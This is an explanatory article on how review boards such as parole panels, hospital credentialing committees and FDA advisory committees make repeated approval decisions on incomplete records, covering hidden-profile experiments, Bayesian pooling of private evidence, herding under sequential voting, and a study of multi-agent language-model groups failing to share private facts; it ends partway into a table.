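# Repeated approval decisions on incomplete records and the failure to pool information

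## What does it mean to approve something on an incomplete record?

A review body, or board, is a group with authority to approve, renew, defer or refuse a person, a product or a system. Much of its work is repeated approval, which means deciding again on someone or something that has already passed a review, or on the next version of it. The members base each decision on the record, which is the evidence they have at the time. Records often have gaps, where relevant evidence is missing because someone withheld it, nobody sent it on or nobody gathered it.

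Parole is a familiar case. The Parole Board for England and Wales deals with 22,000 cases a year, and in each it asks whether a prisoner would be a significant risk to the public after release. A prisoner it refuses becomes eligible for another review within two years, according to the Parole Board's *How we make our decisions* (2020). American hospitals decide which doctors may treat patients on their premises, and they review each doctor at intervals. Federal law requires them to check the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential register of adverse reports, when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards, as NPDB's *Hospitals* explains. In the European Union, makers of many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Article 56 of the regulation, in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device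 Regulation)*, limits each certificate to five years before a re-assessment. AI developers face the same kind of decision whenever they have a new model to release.

A record can be incomplete without any misconduct. The rules that govern the Parole Board (2019), as amended in 2026, list what the Secretary of State must send to a panel, and mark several items "if available". These include the trial judge's comments at sentencing, the reports that the sentencing court read and, if a released prisoner has been returned to custody, the witness and police statements about the alleged new offence. A file can therefore satisfy the rules and still lack the police account of the events that put the prisoner back in prison.

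### Where pooling fails

Information pooling means combining evidence from different people, organisations or earlier reviews into one judgement. It can fail among members at a meeting, between organisations, or from one review to the next.

A board's record can be incomplete even when one of its members knows the missing fact, because the board cannot use a fact that the member never mentions. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) distinguishes shared information, which every member knows before the discussion, from unshared information, which only one member knows. (A fact that two members of four know lies somewhere between.) The hardest case is the hidden profile, a decision in which each member's own facts favour the worse option and only the combined facts show the better one.

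Sometimes the evidence exists but another organisation holds it. Parole panels, for example, rely on a dossier that a casework section of the prison and probation service prepares, as the Parole Board's *What is Parole and how does it work* describes. The American data bank is meant to pool what hospitals know about doctors, but it can hold only what they report. Hospitals must report actions that restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days and resignations under investigation, so they may not have to report a shorter suspension. Some hospitals also fail to report what they should. According to an article that the law firm Rivkin Radler (2021) reprinted, at least two hospitals quietly ended the privileges of Christopher Duntsch, a Dallas surgeon later sentenced to life in prison for his practice of medicine, without reporting him. Another hospital that checked the data bank would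 have found no entry from either. Applicants can also withhold unfavourable information.

The remaining failure can occur over time, when a later board never sees the doubts of an earlier one or treats the earlier approval as evidence in its own right. This could easily happen in European re-certification. Under the current regulations, re-certification looks mainly at changes since the last certificate and at experience with the product on the market, and does not repeat the full assessment, according to the trade association COCIR's *Re-certification under MDR/IVDR FAQs* (2025). This is sensible if the first assessment was sound, but if the first file had a gap, the second review may have no occasion to find it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic risk-based reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal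 to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). In May 2026 the industry body MedTech Europe, in *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), was still urging Parliament and Council to act on the proposal. Changing the timetable would not settle how much of the original evidence reviewers read each time.

All of these are failures to bring together evidence that someone holds. A board can pool everything its members know and still lack evidence that nobody has gathered. If no one has tested a device in children, the members can't learn how it behaves in children by talking to each other; someone has to run the test. Stasser and Titus allowed for this in a footnote to their definition of the "best" choice. They meant the choice that the group's combined information supports, and they granted that a fuller set of facts might favour another.

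### Four members, four concerns

An example shows how much a failure to pool information can matter. Suppose a board of four must decide whether a system is safe enough to approve, and its approval threshold, the lowest probability of safety it will accept, is 80 per cent.

It is easiest to do the sums in odds. Odds of 9 to 1 that the system is safe mean nine chances in ten, or 90 per cent. Let these be the prior odds, the odds before the board looks at any evidence about this particular system; perhaps nine in ten comparable systems have turned out safe. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. If 60 in 100 safe systems would earn a certain favourable test report, and 20 in 100 unsafe ones would earn it too, the report favours safety 3 to 1. To take account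 of the evidence, one multiplies:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

All four members have read such a report, which raises their odds that the system is safe from 9-to-1 to 27-to-1. Each member also has one concern that the others do not know about. For example, one has heard about a fault from a former user, and another has noticed an odd reading in a log. Each of the four concerns is three times as likely to arise if the system is unsafe as if it is safe, so each divides the odds of safety by three.

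| Evidence taken into account | Odds that the system is safe | Probability | At an 80 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds only | 9 to 1 | 90% | approve |
| Report | 27 to 1 | 96% | approve |
| Report and one concern | 9 to 1 | 90% | approve |
| Report and two concerns | 3 to 1 | 75% | refuse |
| Report and three concerns | 1 to 1 | 50% | refuse |
| Report and all four concerns | 1 to 3 | 25% | refuse |

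Each member's own evidence matches the third line of the table, which puts the probability of safety at 90 per cent. That is well above the threshold, so each member votes yes and the board approves unanimously. Their combined evidence puts the probability at 25 per cent. Nobody has reasoned badly from what he or she knows, but every member has counted all of the good news and only a quarter of the bad. If two members had compared notes, they would have changed their votes.

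Averaging the members' opinions does not help. The average of four 90s is 90, however much extra weight the better-informed members receive. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) opens by asking what probability a group should give a hypothesis if every member gives it 70 per cent. The answer depends on the members' starting probabilities and what each has learned since. Suppose two people both say 75 per cent, each on separate evidence. If both started at 50 per cent, each has found evidence in favour, and together they should be at 90. If both started at 90, each has found evidence against, and together they should be at 50. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) concludes that a group whose members all have the same information and interpret it the same way has no reason to depart from a view they all hold, but a group whose members have different private information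 may have excellent reason to.

Dietrich also proved, more surprisingly, that the members need not disclose their facts at all. Each need only state two probabilities, one based on the shared evidence alone and one based on everything they now know. Expressed in odds, and for a group that agrees about the shared evidence, his formula multiplies the members' present odds together, then divides by the odds on the shared evidence alone, once for every member after the first. The division is needed because all four members' odds include the shared evidence, which should count only once. In the example this gives 9⁴ ÷ 27³, or 6,561 ÷ 19,683, which is 1 to 3, as before. A plain yes or no conveys much less. Parole panels of more than one member decide by majority under the Parole Board's rules, and a vote count alone cannot distinguish four members whom the file reassured from four whom something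 else has made uneasy.

### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that, among unsafe systems, the presence of one of the four concerns makes the others neither more nor less likely, and that the same holds among safe systems. Across all systems, two concerns will usually occur together because both are more common in unsafe ones, but this doesn't violate the assumption. Dietrich called the assumption strong but very common.

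It fails most obviously when the concerns have one source. If all four members have heard about the same incident from different people, there is one concern in the room and not four. The pooled odds are then 9 to 1, and the unanimous yes was right. Most real cases would presumably fall in between. Suppose that the first concern counts 3 to 1 against safety, and that each of the others, because it partly repeats what the board already knows, counts only 1.5 to 1. The pooled odds are then about 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent, and the board should still refuse. If each of the others counts only 1.3 to 1, the board just clears its threshold. So correlation weakens the case against approval, and a moderate amount of it does not rescue the vote. (Dependence can occasionally work the other way, since two facts that look harmless apart may be alarming together.)

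The other assumption is that each member has judged the weight of his or her own concern correctly and without bias. Dietrich's formula uses each member's estimate as given because the others have not seen the evidence behind it and may not be able to judge it even from a description. A member who treats a trivial concern as a grave one therefore lowers the whole group's figure. Members must also agree on how to weigh the shared report. If they don't, the group has no common starting point, and Dietrich could only suggest ways of choosing one, such as averaging the members' views of the shared evidence.

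The figures here are invented, and real concerns do not come with likelihood ratios, but the argument does not depend on the particular numbers. Whenever all the voters share the reassuring evidence and the worrying evidence is scattered among them, their individual votes will lean towards approval more than the combined evidence warrants.

### Wrong approval and wrong refusal

A board can err by approving something unsafe or by refusing something safe. Its threshold for approval depends on how bad it considers each error. If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the board should approve only when the probability of safety is above 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1). The threshold would be 50 per cent if the board considered the two errors equally bad, and about 99 per cent if it considered a wrong approval a hundred times worse.

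Poor pooling can lead members to refuse something safe as well as to approve something unsafe. In the reverse of the earlier example, the four members start from even odds with no shared report, and each has one private fact that favours safety 3 to 1. Each member puts the probability of safety at 75 per cent and votes no. Their combined evidence gives odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent, so they have refused something that is very probably safe.

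A decision can be wrong on the evidence and still turn out well. When the probability of safety is 25 per cent, one system in four is safe, so a board that approves such systems will sometimes be lucky, and the absence of an accident does not make the vote a good one. A board that pools all its information and refuses at 25 per cent may also be refusing a safe system, and a test that nobody has yet run might show that it is safe. In the example, a new result favouring safety by 12 to 1 would bring the odds of safety from 1 to 3 back up to 4 to 1, exactly the threshold for approval.

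An incomplete record makes a decision wrong only if the missing evidence would have moved the odds across the threshold. Suppose only one of the four members had a concern and kept quiet about it. The other three vote on odds of 27 to 1 when the full evidence supports 9 to 1, but both are high enough to justify approval.

The parole rules in England and Wales make much the same distinction. The Parole Board may set aside a final decision to release a prisoner because it lacked some information, but only if the reviewer is satisfied that the Board would not have directed release with that information, and that setting the decision aside is in the interests of justice. Someone must also raise the matter before the prisoner leaves prison. By then the reviewer has the missing information, whereas a board that knows only that something is missing has to judge how much it might matter without having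 seen it.

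## Why do board members leave out what only they know?

The four board members in the example above approve a system they would have refused if they had told each other their concerns. None of them has anything to gain by keeping quiet. In studies since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people often fail to share what only they know, even when they want the right answer and have met to discuss it.

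### An election with a hidden winner

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four psychology students to act as a political caucus and choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 items about each candidate, such as his grades, his hobbies and his views on dormitory visiting hours. They used other students' earlier ratings of the items to make Candidate A the best choice, with twice as many merits as either rival and no more faults.

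In 18 groups every member read all 48 items. In the rest each member read ten items about each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The four members together still held everything. For 21 of these groups the researchers dealt out the items like this:

| Candidate | Full profile: merits, neutral items, faults | What each member read: merits, neutral items, faults |
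|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 1 |

All four members knew every one of A's faults, but each knew only two of his eight merits. They all knew every one of B's merits but only some of his faults, so B looked by far the best to everyone. In the remaining 18 groups, two members had sheets that favoured B and two had sheets that favoured C, because Stasser and Titus thought disagreement might make the discussion more thorough.

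Before their discussion, the students studied their sheets, wrote down a private preference, handed the sheets in and listed what they could remember. All of them had been warned in the instructions that the others might have information they lacked.

The fully informed groups chose A 83 per cent of the time. The groups with divided information chose him 18 per cent of the time, or in 7 of the 38 groups that reached a decision (one other never did). Talking did not help, since among the students whose sheets all pointed to B, support for B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it, while support for A fell from 25 per cent to 20. Disagreement between B's supporters and C's did not make groups more likely to discover A either.

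A sixth of the fully informed groups also failed to choose A, presumably because people differ about what they want in a student president. The harm should therefore be measured from 83 percent rather than 100, but the drop to 18 percent is still very large.

The members' initial preferences decided the outcome. Across the whole experiment, 31 groups began with three or four members preferring the same candidate, and 30 of them chose that candidate. No group with divided information chose A unless at least two members had preferred him before the discussion.

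After the discussion, the students again listed what they could remember. The researchers had scattered most of the winner's faults among them, so pooling their facts should have taught them many more of those faults. They remembered no significantly greater share of the faults than before, but they did remember more of the winner's merits, which most of them had already read. Even members of the fully informed groups recalled fewer of the winner's faults after talking than before. These results fit the votes, though recall is only indirect evidence of what people said in the discussion.

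### Four chances against one

Part of the explanation requires no bias in anybody. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, and a fact that one person knows has one. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* of the members who know it stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so

probability that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

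If *p* is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that one member knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. This gap arises even though each member is equally likely to mention either fact if they know it. Adding members widens the gap. On a board of ten, the shared fact comes up 97 per cent of the time, while the unshared fact still comes up 30 per cent of the time.

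This is enough to reverse the result in the student election. With *p* at 0.3, the groups that leaned towards B would on average hear three of A's four faults and between two and three of his eight merits. They would hear three of B's four merits and about one of his four faults. Anyone who took that conversation as a fair sample of the evidence would vote for B.

Stasser and Titus expected real discussions to be more lopsided than this. In their biased sampling model, members more readily remember facts that support the candidate they currently favour, and they feel they are supposed to argue for him. A fact that only one person knows is therefore even less likely to come up if it counts against that person's favourite.

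The probability *p* must vary widely between facts. A member who knows that an applicant has a conviction for fraud will almost certainly say so, and when *p* is 0.9, a fact that only one member knows comes up nine times in ten. Sampling matters most for facts that the member who knows them thinks are minor, like an odd reading in a log. The importance of these facts may also become clear only when they are combined with what another member knows.

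### Forgetting, and remembering wrongly

One reason for a low *p* is that people forget. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (2009), Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the election with students, paying each group member a dollar for every merit of the winning candidate and deducting 50 cents for every fault. They replaced the descriptions with ratings of positive, neutral or negative so that the students' political tastes could not affect their choices.

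When the groups worked from memory, they found the best candidate in 2 of 18 decisions, which is worse than guessing. When they could bring their sheets into the discussion, they found him in all 12 decisions. Practice may have contributed, because the decisions with sheets always came last, but it seldom has such a sudden effect. None of the six groups succeeded in the third round, and all six did in the fourth.

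According to the sampling formula, even if members passed on everything they recalled, each would have needed to recall 58 per cent of the ratings for the group to have an even chance of pooling them successfully. On average they recalled about 33 per cent. Much of the failure to pool information therefore has nothing to do with reluctance to speak.

A second experiment reduced the number of characteristics to seven per candidate, of which each member saw four. Members now recalled 85 per cent of their information correctly, which should have led to the right choice 78 per cent of the time. Groups chose correctly in 14 of 40 decisions, or 35 per cent. That is much better than the members' own first preferences, of which 5 per cent were right, but about what guessing among three candidates would achieve.

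Lightle and colleagues traced most of the shortfall to facts that people remembered wrongly. Members misremembered about 13 per cent of the ratings, for example recalling a plus as a minus. Groups corrected 124 of 141 such errors when every member had seen the rating, but nobody could correct an error about a rating that only one person had seen. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the worse option, so members who honestly correct each other's errors restore the case for the wrong candidate but leave errors in the case for the right one. The researchers estimated that the groups would have been right about 67 per cent of the time if members could have corrected private errors at the same rate.

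These groups were not hiding anything. In 93 per cent of decisions they chose the candidate who came out best, or joint best, on the checklist they had filled in together. But the checklist had a space for every characteristic, so each member knew which facts the group wanted. A board's form has no space for something a member heard from a former user of the product. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who are willing to share information can fail to do so because they don't remember it, but weaker evidence that board members are willing to share it.

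Real boards have their papers in front of them, but the papers mostly contain what everyone has read. What only one member knows, such as what was said in a telephone call or a remark at a conference, may exist only in that member's memory, where nobody else can check it.

### Hearing a fact and giving it too little weight

Getting a fact into the discussion does not guarantee that it will affect the vote. If each member of the earlier board of four, with its shared report and four private concerns, mentions his or her concern with probability 0.3, the chance that all four stay silent is only 24 per cent. If just one speaks, each of the other three knows of two concerns, puts the probability of safety at 75 per cent and votes no. The one who spoke has learned nothing new and still votes yes. Silence alone should therefore lead this board to a wrong approval only about a quarter of the time.

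Now suppose the listeners undervalue the concern, counting it as 1.5 to 1 against safety when it should count as 3 to 1. Their odds of safety fall from 9 to 1 only to 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent, and they approve. They would do the same at any weight below 2.25 to 1.

Opinions that members form before a meeting can weaken the influence of a fact that only one of them knows. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, asked three-person groups to estimate students' course grades. They varied whether one, two or all three members knew each relevant fact beforehand. The more members who knew a fact, the more it influenced the group's estimate, and most of that influence came through the opinions people brought with them. For example, if a group roughly averages its members' views, a fact that should lower an estimate by six points will lower the average by six when all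 three members have already taken it into account. If only one has, the average falls by two, unless the discussion changes the others' minds.

Even when all the facts are shared, people often keep their first preference. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, tested this without a live group. People formed a preference from some of the facts, then read an account of a discussion that included all of them. Many kept their first choice, and they thought better of the facts that agreed with it. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, cite this work to support the point that people are reluctant to abandon their first judgement when others present contrary facts. If that is right, a group can discuss all the facts and still make the wrong decision.

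Some of the discounting is reasonable. Lightle and colleagues recount Stewart and Stasser's suggestion that groups trust shared facts more because a second person can vouch for them, while an unshared fact rests on one person's word. A listener who knows that colleagues misremember one fact in eight should allow for such errors. But a second person's confirmation is often weaker evidence than it seems. If four members agree about a line in the applicant's file, they confirm that the line is there but not that it is true, because they all read the same page.

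*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* also attributes part of the failure to pool information to people's inability to correct for repetition. Shared arguments come up repeatedly, and a merit that three speakers mention may feel like three merits. Dietrich's formula counts shared evidence only once, but people in a meeting have no such procedure and are unlikely to notice that they need one.

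### Physicians and real board members

Much of this research used students with no experience of the decision and no reason to care about it. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, studied physicians, who had experience of diagnosis and reason to care about it. Teams of three diagnosed two invented cases, with some facts known to all three members and the rest divided among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the shared facts and brought them up earlier. If a team stops talking once it has a plausible diagnosis, facts that only one member knows may therefore never come up.

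The team leaders repeated more of the case information than the other members did, and they repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. This suggests that a good chairman can help a group pool its information.

*Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), a second report on physician teams, found that diagnoses were more accurate when the teams pooled more of their unshared facts. Pooling more of the shared ones made no such difference. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found much the same when groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended on how much unshared information the groups discussed and on what members had preferred beforehand, but not on how much shared information they discussed. So going over the common file again seems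 to do harm mainly by using up time that could be spent on something else.

*Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiment closest to ordinary practice. Each of its 24 teams had a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student, who each watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing the patient. In half of the cases, only one version included the crucial fact, and the teams gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in those cases. Patients do tell different things to different people, so dividing the facts this way is not especially artificial.

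Coffeng and colleagues recruited 141 supervisory and managing board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, put them into groups of three and asked each group to choose a manager from three candidates. The best candidate had seven good characteristics and three bad ones, but each person saw only three of the good ones and all three bad ones. The other two candidates each had four good characteristics and six bad ones, but each person saw all four good ones and only two of the bad ones. In a pre-test, eight board members who saw all the information each picked the best candidate. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only eight (19 per cent) picked that candidate.

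That is almost exactly the students' figure. The initial majority got its way in 29 of the 35 groups that had one. The board members were fairly confident that they had chosen correctly. Those in successful groups were not significantly more confident than the rest, and the groups that finished soonest tended to be the most confident. On this evidence, a board cannot tell from its own satisfaction with a discussion whether its members have pooled what they know.

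The participants had to memorise the information without making notes, and had only 15 minutes to discuss a fictitious vacancy. The researchers could not record the discussions, so we do not know whether participants failed to mention the facts or mentioned them without changing the outcome. The study shows that board experience does not prevent people from doing badly under these conditions, but the same people might do better in their own boardrooms, with their own papers and a week to read them.

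### How often does a board face such a division of facts?

The overall result is well established. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, summarises its finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Stasser and Titus's own figures, 83 and 18 per cent, differ by a factor of about 4.6.

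A separate meta-analysis, of 45 effects from 20 publications, found a less dramatic bias in what groups talk about. Groups did discuss shared facts more than unshared ones, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected. The difference was smaller when groups had few options to choose from and less than half an hour to talk, and smaller in hidden profiles than in tasks where the options were equally attractive. An approval board usually has few options, so its discussions may be less lopsided than most. The two findings are compatible because a group can spend a fair amount of its time on unshared facts and still vote as its members intended to before the meeting.

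A more serious objection to applying these findings to boards is that the experimenters chose who would know what, so that every member would start out preferring the wrong option. Stasser and Titus gave an example of a division that does little harm. Suppose seven facts favour one option and four favour the other. Three members share one fact on each side and divide the rest evenly. Each then has three facts for the better option and two for the worse, so all three prefer the better option before the discussion starts, and it hardly matters what they leave out.

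If unshared facts were distributed among members at random, most boards would be in roughly that position. The 18 per cent success rate applies only when the members' separate information misleads them all in the same direction, so it does not estimate how often committees in general decide well. None of these experiments measures how common that situation is among parole panels, credentialing committees or other groups.

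Approval procedures may well produce such cases more often than chance would, even if nobody intends it. The applicant's evidence usually goes to every member in the same file, and the applicant has good reason to make it reassuring. Warnings are more likely to reach one member at a time, for example from an old colleague or a customer the member knows.

Many boards, however, have little to pool. If the members all read the same dossier and know nothing else about the applicant, they have nothing unshared to contribute, and any missing information must never have reached the dossier. The risk of failing to pool information is greatest when members have separate contacts with the applicant or different technical specialities, which is often why they were appointed.

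### Groups of language models

Organisations have begun to give group decisions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Several copies of a model exchange messages and then vote. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, to test whether such groups pool information any better than people do.

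In one of the tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate their neighbours. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look the worst of three destinations. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. No single private fact is enough to decide the question, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so everyone should go to North Hill by road.

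The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, models with divided information chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, whereas a single model with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent after discussion and 98 per cent with full information. At the other end GPT-5-Nano gained nothing by talking. Being good at the problem alone did not reliably make a model good at it in company. (These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.)

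Li and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, write most of the tasks, and kept only those that copies of GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the facts and seldom without all of them. The tasks were therefore bound to be difficult at the start, but the selection did not determine how little the discussion would help.

For comparison they recruited 96 people online, in 24 groups of four, and gave them three of the tasks. Each group had 15 minutes to chat, and members earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group agreed on it. The figures are the percentages of members, or of copies of GPT-4.1, who chose correctly on those three tasks:

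| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People scored lower than GPT-4.1 when given all the information, but higher when they had to share it through discussion. Discussion closed about half of the gap between people's starting score and their fully informed score, compared with less than a third for GPT-4.1. The exact fractions may not be reliable because they come from only three tasks.

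The models failed almost entirely because they didn't share their facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every copy of GPT-4.1 disclose all its information in its first message, and accuracy rose from 3.7 per cent to 92.6. By contrast, the human readers who saw every fact still kept to their first choice. The standard instructions may have contributed to the models' failure by telling each one to keep its messages to a sentence or two. But brevity cannot be the whole explanation, because in a task like the evacuation each copy had only one private fact and many turns to mention it. Asking the copies to share everything raised accuracy on three tasks to 47 per cent, still far below the level reached with forced disclosure.

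Larger groups of models gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The researchers tested each size on only a handful of tasks, and used different tasks for each, so group size may not be the only cause. Still, we would expect some decline with size, because the right answer in these tasks depends on every private fact. If each member has a 70 percent chance of mentioning their own fact, all the facts come out 34 percent of the time in a group of three and 8 percent of the time in a group of seven.

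## Which voting and discussion rules bring out more information?

Most of the groups in these experiments could talk and vote however they liked, but real boards have rules about who votes first, how many yes votes an approval needs and who speaks when, and they can change them. The order of voting is a good place to start because its effect is easy to calculate and a regulator changed it in 2007, with transcripts of the meetings available from before and after the change.

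### How a herd starts

Suppose the members of a board vote aloud, one after another, on a system that is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each member has private evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, and hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. All of them want to vote correctly and consider approving an unsafe system as bad as rejecting a safe one. Sensible members will then herd, meaning they will vote with earlier voters even when their own evidence points the other way.

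One favourable piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1 in favour of safety. An unfavourable one counts equally against it. The vote then goes like this:

1. The first member votes according to her own evidence, so everyone can infer what that evidence was.
2. The second member votes the same way if his evidence agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume that he then goes by his own.
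3. If the first two votes are both yes, the third member infers two favourable pieces of evidence, which make the odds of safety 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. Unfavourable evidence of her own brings the odds down only to 7 to 3, a 70 per cent probability of safety. She votes yes whatever her evidence.
4. The fourth member realises that the third vote reveals nothing about the third member's evidence. He is therefore in exactly the position she was in, and he votes yes too, as does everyone after him.

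Twenty yes votes can reflect the evidence of only two people. Two early no votes also start a herd. If the first two votes differ, the third member is in the same position as the first.

If the system is unsafe, the first two members both have misleading evidence 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both have correct evidence 49 per cent of the time. Otherwise they disagree and the process begins again. The probability that the board eventually settles on yes is therefore

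0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

or 15.5 per cent. Adding members does not reduce it. After six votes a herd has formed 93 per cent of the time, and from then on nobody's private evidence has any effect. By contrast, a majority of 15 members who vote independently approves an unsafe system only 5 per cent of the time. Even an endless sequential vote does only slightly better than a majority of five independent voters, who go wrong 16.3 per cent of the time. (If a second member with conflicting evidence tosses a coin instead of following his own, the sequential vote goes wrong almost 25 per cent of the time.)

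The model leaves out a good deal. In practice, some members have much stronger evidence than others, and one of these members may stop the rest from following earlier votes. More importantly, the board loses information because later voters hear only a yes, without the evidence behind it. If each voter gave the evidence along with the vote, later voters could combine all of it without losing any.

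### The FDA stops voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines and medical devices can be sold, asks committees of outside experts for advice on its harder cases. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud in seat order and explained their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later, the chairman called first on Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

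Since the change, all the members vote at once and explain their votes afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, quote two reasons from the agency's guidance. Early votes might sway later ones, and remarks during the voting might alter what members thought the question meant. The guidance also cited economists' models of herding. Those models describe people who see each other's decisions but never talk, whereas an FDA committee usually spends a day discussing before it votes.

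Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how much panelists had herded. They concluded that around half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9 per cent of sequential votes were actual herd votes. The second figure is lower because the earlier votes usually agree with a panelist's own view, or the panelist's own evidence is strong enough to outweigh them.

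In a later presentation of the same work, Newham and Midjord (2021) describe data consisting of 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions under sequential voting and 29 per cent under simultaneous voting. This fall does not prove herding, since the later questions may have been harder. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which each member has private evidence of varying strength and some members also take account of the votes they have heard. They used the exact order of yes and no votes under sequential voting to estimate how many members were influenced in this way. The simultaneous votes, which members cast without knowing how others had voted, help to show how good the members' own evidence was. The estimated error rate of that evidence is 20 per cent, so these experts are better informed than the voters in the example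 above.

Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, were more inclined to follow earlier voters than regular members were (55 per cent against 38). This matters for any board that brings in an outside specialist for a difficult case, because the person who knows most about the case may also be the most likely to defer. Newham and Midjord also point out that herds can form around the right decision as well as the wrong one. Wrong herds are rare in their model, but they are the reason simultaneous voting does better.

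### Did the members vote differently or talk differently?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study in *Management Science*, offers another explanation of the same change. Members who know they will hear other people's votes before casting their own have less need to take part in the discussion. If everyone votes at once, the discussion is their last chance to find out what the others think, so they have more reason to ask.

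The researchers read the transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, which included 1,091 votes. Unanimity fell from about 45 per cent of votes to 26 per cent. Adjusting for factors such as product type, committee make-up and question wording raised the second figure to 32 per cent.

The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion with software that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The more widely a meeting ranges, the more spread out its words are. After the change, the spread grew by about 3 per cent per dimension on average. Members also addressed more of their questions to each other by name (9.9 per cent, up from 8.0) and shared the speaking time more evenly. The researchers estimate that broader discussion accounts for 52.5 per cent of the fall in unanimity. Once they allowed for it, the remaining effect of the voting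 rule was no longer statistically significant.

Herding may still have contributed. The remaining effect was nearly as large as the effect of discussion, though the data were too noisy to distinguish it from zero. Newham and Midjord's simulations suggest that herding alone could produce most of the difference. With a starting probability of 80 per cent that the right answer was yes, their simulated committees were unanimous 43 per cent of the time under sequential voting and 29 per cent under simultaneous voting. But their model does not allow for a change in the discussion. It uses the simultaneous votes to estimate the quality of members' evidence, so if members were learning more from each other after 2007, some of the estimated herding may be something else.

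A wider spread of words, the measure of discussion here, does not necessarily mean that a member shared a fact the others didn't know. The products might have become more complicated, or members might have talked more about risks after the Vioxx scandal. In this analysis, anything that both broadened discussion and divided committees around 2007 would look like an effect of the voting rule.

A smaller study suggests that some influence occurs before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on one FDA devices panel between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority. In sequential votes, this is compatible with herding, since early voters who attract followers end up in the majority. But the pattern also appeared in simultaneous votes, where members had no earlier votes to follow. Early speakers may have already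 persuaded others during the discussion, which a voting rule can't prevent.

Simultaneous voting also has a drawback. Under the old rule, a late voter could hear an earlier voter's reasons and be persuaded by good ones. Now members give their reasons after the vote. The change therefore helps only if members share what they know before voting, which takes time. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) fitted a different model to FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that cutting the discussion short would usually make recommendations much less accurate. In their model, members learn from the public answers of the company and the FDA's staff, not from each other's private knowledge. Their result supports giving members time to ask questions, but it does not show how well members share what they already know.

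### Did the committees recommend better drugs?

The *Management Science* researchers also followed up 215 new drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted withdrawals for safety or effectiveness reasons, and boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety warnings on a medicine's label. A warning that the FDA adds after approval may mean that the committee missed a risk.

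We added the last column of the table. It gives the rate we would expect after the change if the drugs were no safer but had been on the market for half as long, assuming a constant yearly risk of trouble.

| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting | Expected with half the time and no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
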